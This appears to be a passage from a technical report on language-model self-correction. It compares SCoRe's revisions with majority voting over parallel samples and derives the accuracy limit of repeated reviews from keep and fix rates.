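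Repeated correction is more informative. If a model made no use of anything before the marker, its third answer would be no more accurate than its second, because both would be fresh attempts of the same quality. Octopus's accuracy continued to rise with further rounds, so the model was probably using its earlier answers in some way. It may have done so without finding errors, because a model with several answers in its context can choose the most common one, as in an informal majority vote.

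### SCoRe against parallel sampling

Kumar and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for Octopus. They tested two ways of using 32 SCoRe responses per maths problem. Sampling 32 separate answers and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 answers, correcting each one once, and voting on the results raised it by 10.5 points.

This is good evidence that correcting an answer can help more than generating another from scratch. The budget counts responses, not tokens or processing time, and a correction takes a little more compute because the model also has to read the earlier answer. It also has to wait for the first answer to finish, whereas separate answers can be generated at the same time.

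Both sides of the comparison use the SCoRe model, whose first answers were right 60.0% of the time with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token). The model that Kumar and colleagues trained to answer only once scored 61.8%. They don't report a vote over 32 answers from that model, which would be a stricter baseline. The comparison also doesn't show whether SCoRe diagnoses its mistakes. Its training gave much more weight to the second answer than to the first, so the model may have learned to write better solutions in the second turn.

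SCoRe has one advantage over Octopus here, because every second answer in its training was a reply to the first. Its worked examples also keep most of the original solution and change the faulty step, which looks more like correction than a fresh attempt. As with Octopus, removing or replacing the first answer would directly test whether the model is correcting it.

### How far can repeated correction go?

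If one review helps, more reviews might help further. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* predicts the limit from the results of a single review, by applying the first section's formula for the second accuracy over and over. With a for the current accuracy, k for the chance of keeping a right answer (CL) and f for the chance of fixing a wrong one (CS), the accuracy after the next review is

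$$a_{t+1} = a_t\,k + (1 - a_t)\,f$$

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance, so that (1 − a)f = a(1 − k). Solving for a gives the limit:

$$a^* = \frac{f}{1 - k + f}$$

Subtracting the limit from both sides of the first equation shows that each review multiplies the remaining distance by k − f, so after t reviews

$$a_t = a^* - (k - f)^t\,(a^* - a_0)$$

If k and f are constant, the starting accuracy a₀ affects how accuracy changes along the way but not the limit it approaches. Reviewing raises accuracy when the model starts below that limit and lowers it when the model starts above. If an outside check ensures that the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, k is 1 and the limit is 100% for any f above zero. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) describes the same process as a Markov chain, in which an answer moves between right and wrong with fixed probabilities.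 *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also separates the two rates and examines how well they predict results on new tasks.

On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe first answered 60.0% of problems correctly. When it revised its answers, it kept 58.6 of those 60.0 percentage points and corrected 5.8 of the 40.0 points it had gotten wrong.

| Model | First accuracy | k | f | Limit | Distance left after each review |
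|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 70.0% | 9.7% | 24% | 60% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 97.7% | 14.5% | 86% | 83% |

If both models kept reviewing their answers, the base model's accuracy would fall towards 24% and SCoRe's would rise towards 86%. Most of the difference comes from k, the share of correct answers a model keeps after review. With SCoRe's k and the base model's f, the share of wrong answers it fixes, the limit would still be about 81%.

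The limit of 86% depends on only seven spoiled answers out of 500 problems. With 12 spoiled answers, the limit would be 78%.

A bigger problem is the assumption that both rates stay the same from one review to the next. Under that assumption, SCoRe should reach 68% on its third answer and 81% on its tenth. But in the test with ten attempts, its accuracy barely rose after the second. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round, so they warn that later rounds may be less effective.

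Differences between problems would also make the rates change. Suppose SCoRe could always fix 29 of its 200 wrong answers and never fix the other 171. Its first review would still have an f of 14.5%, but its second could fix none of the remaining 171. The theory allows each question its own k and f, but replacing them with averages for a whole test set causes a problem, because the mistakes that are easy to fix disappear first and the average f falls.

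The theory fits better in its own experiments, which cover eight models, eight test sets and five rounds of review. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, k and f stayed nearly constant across rounds, and accuracy reached the same final level whether it started at 0%, 100% or in between. In those experiments, the model saw only its latest answer and a prompt that asked the question again. Because it could try each problem afresh in every round, the rates should be less likely to fall than when a model keeps failing to find the same mistake.
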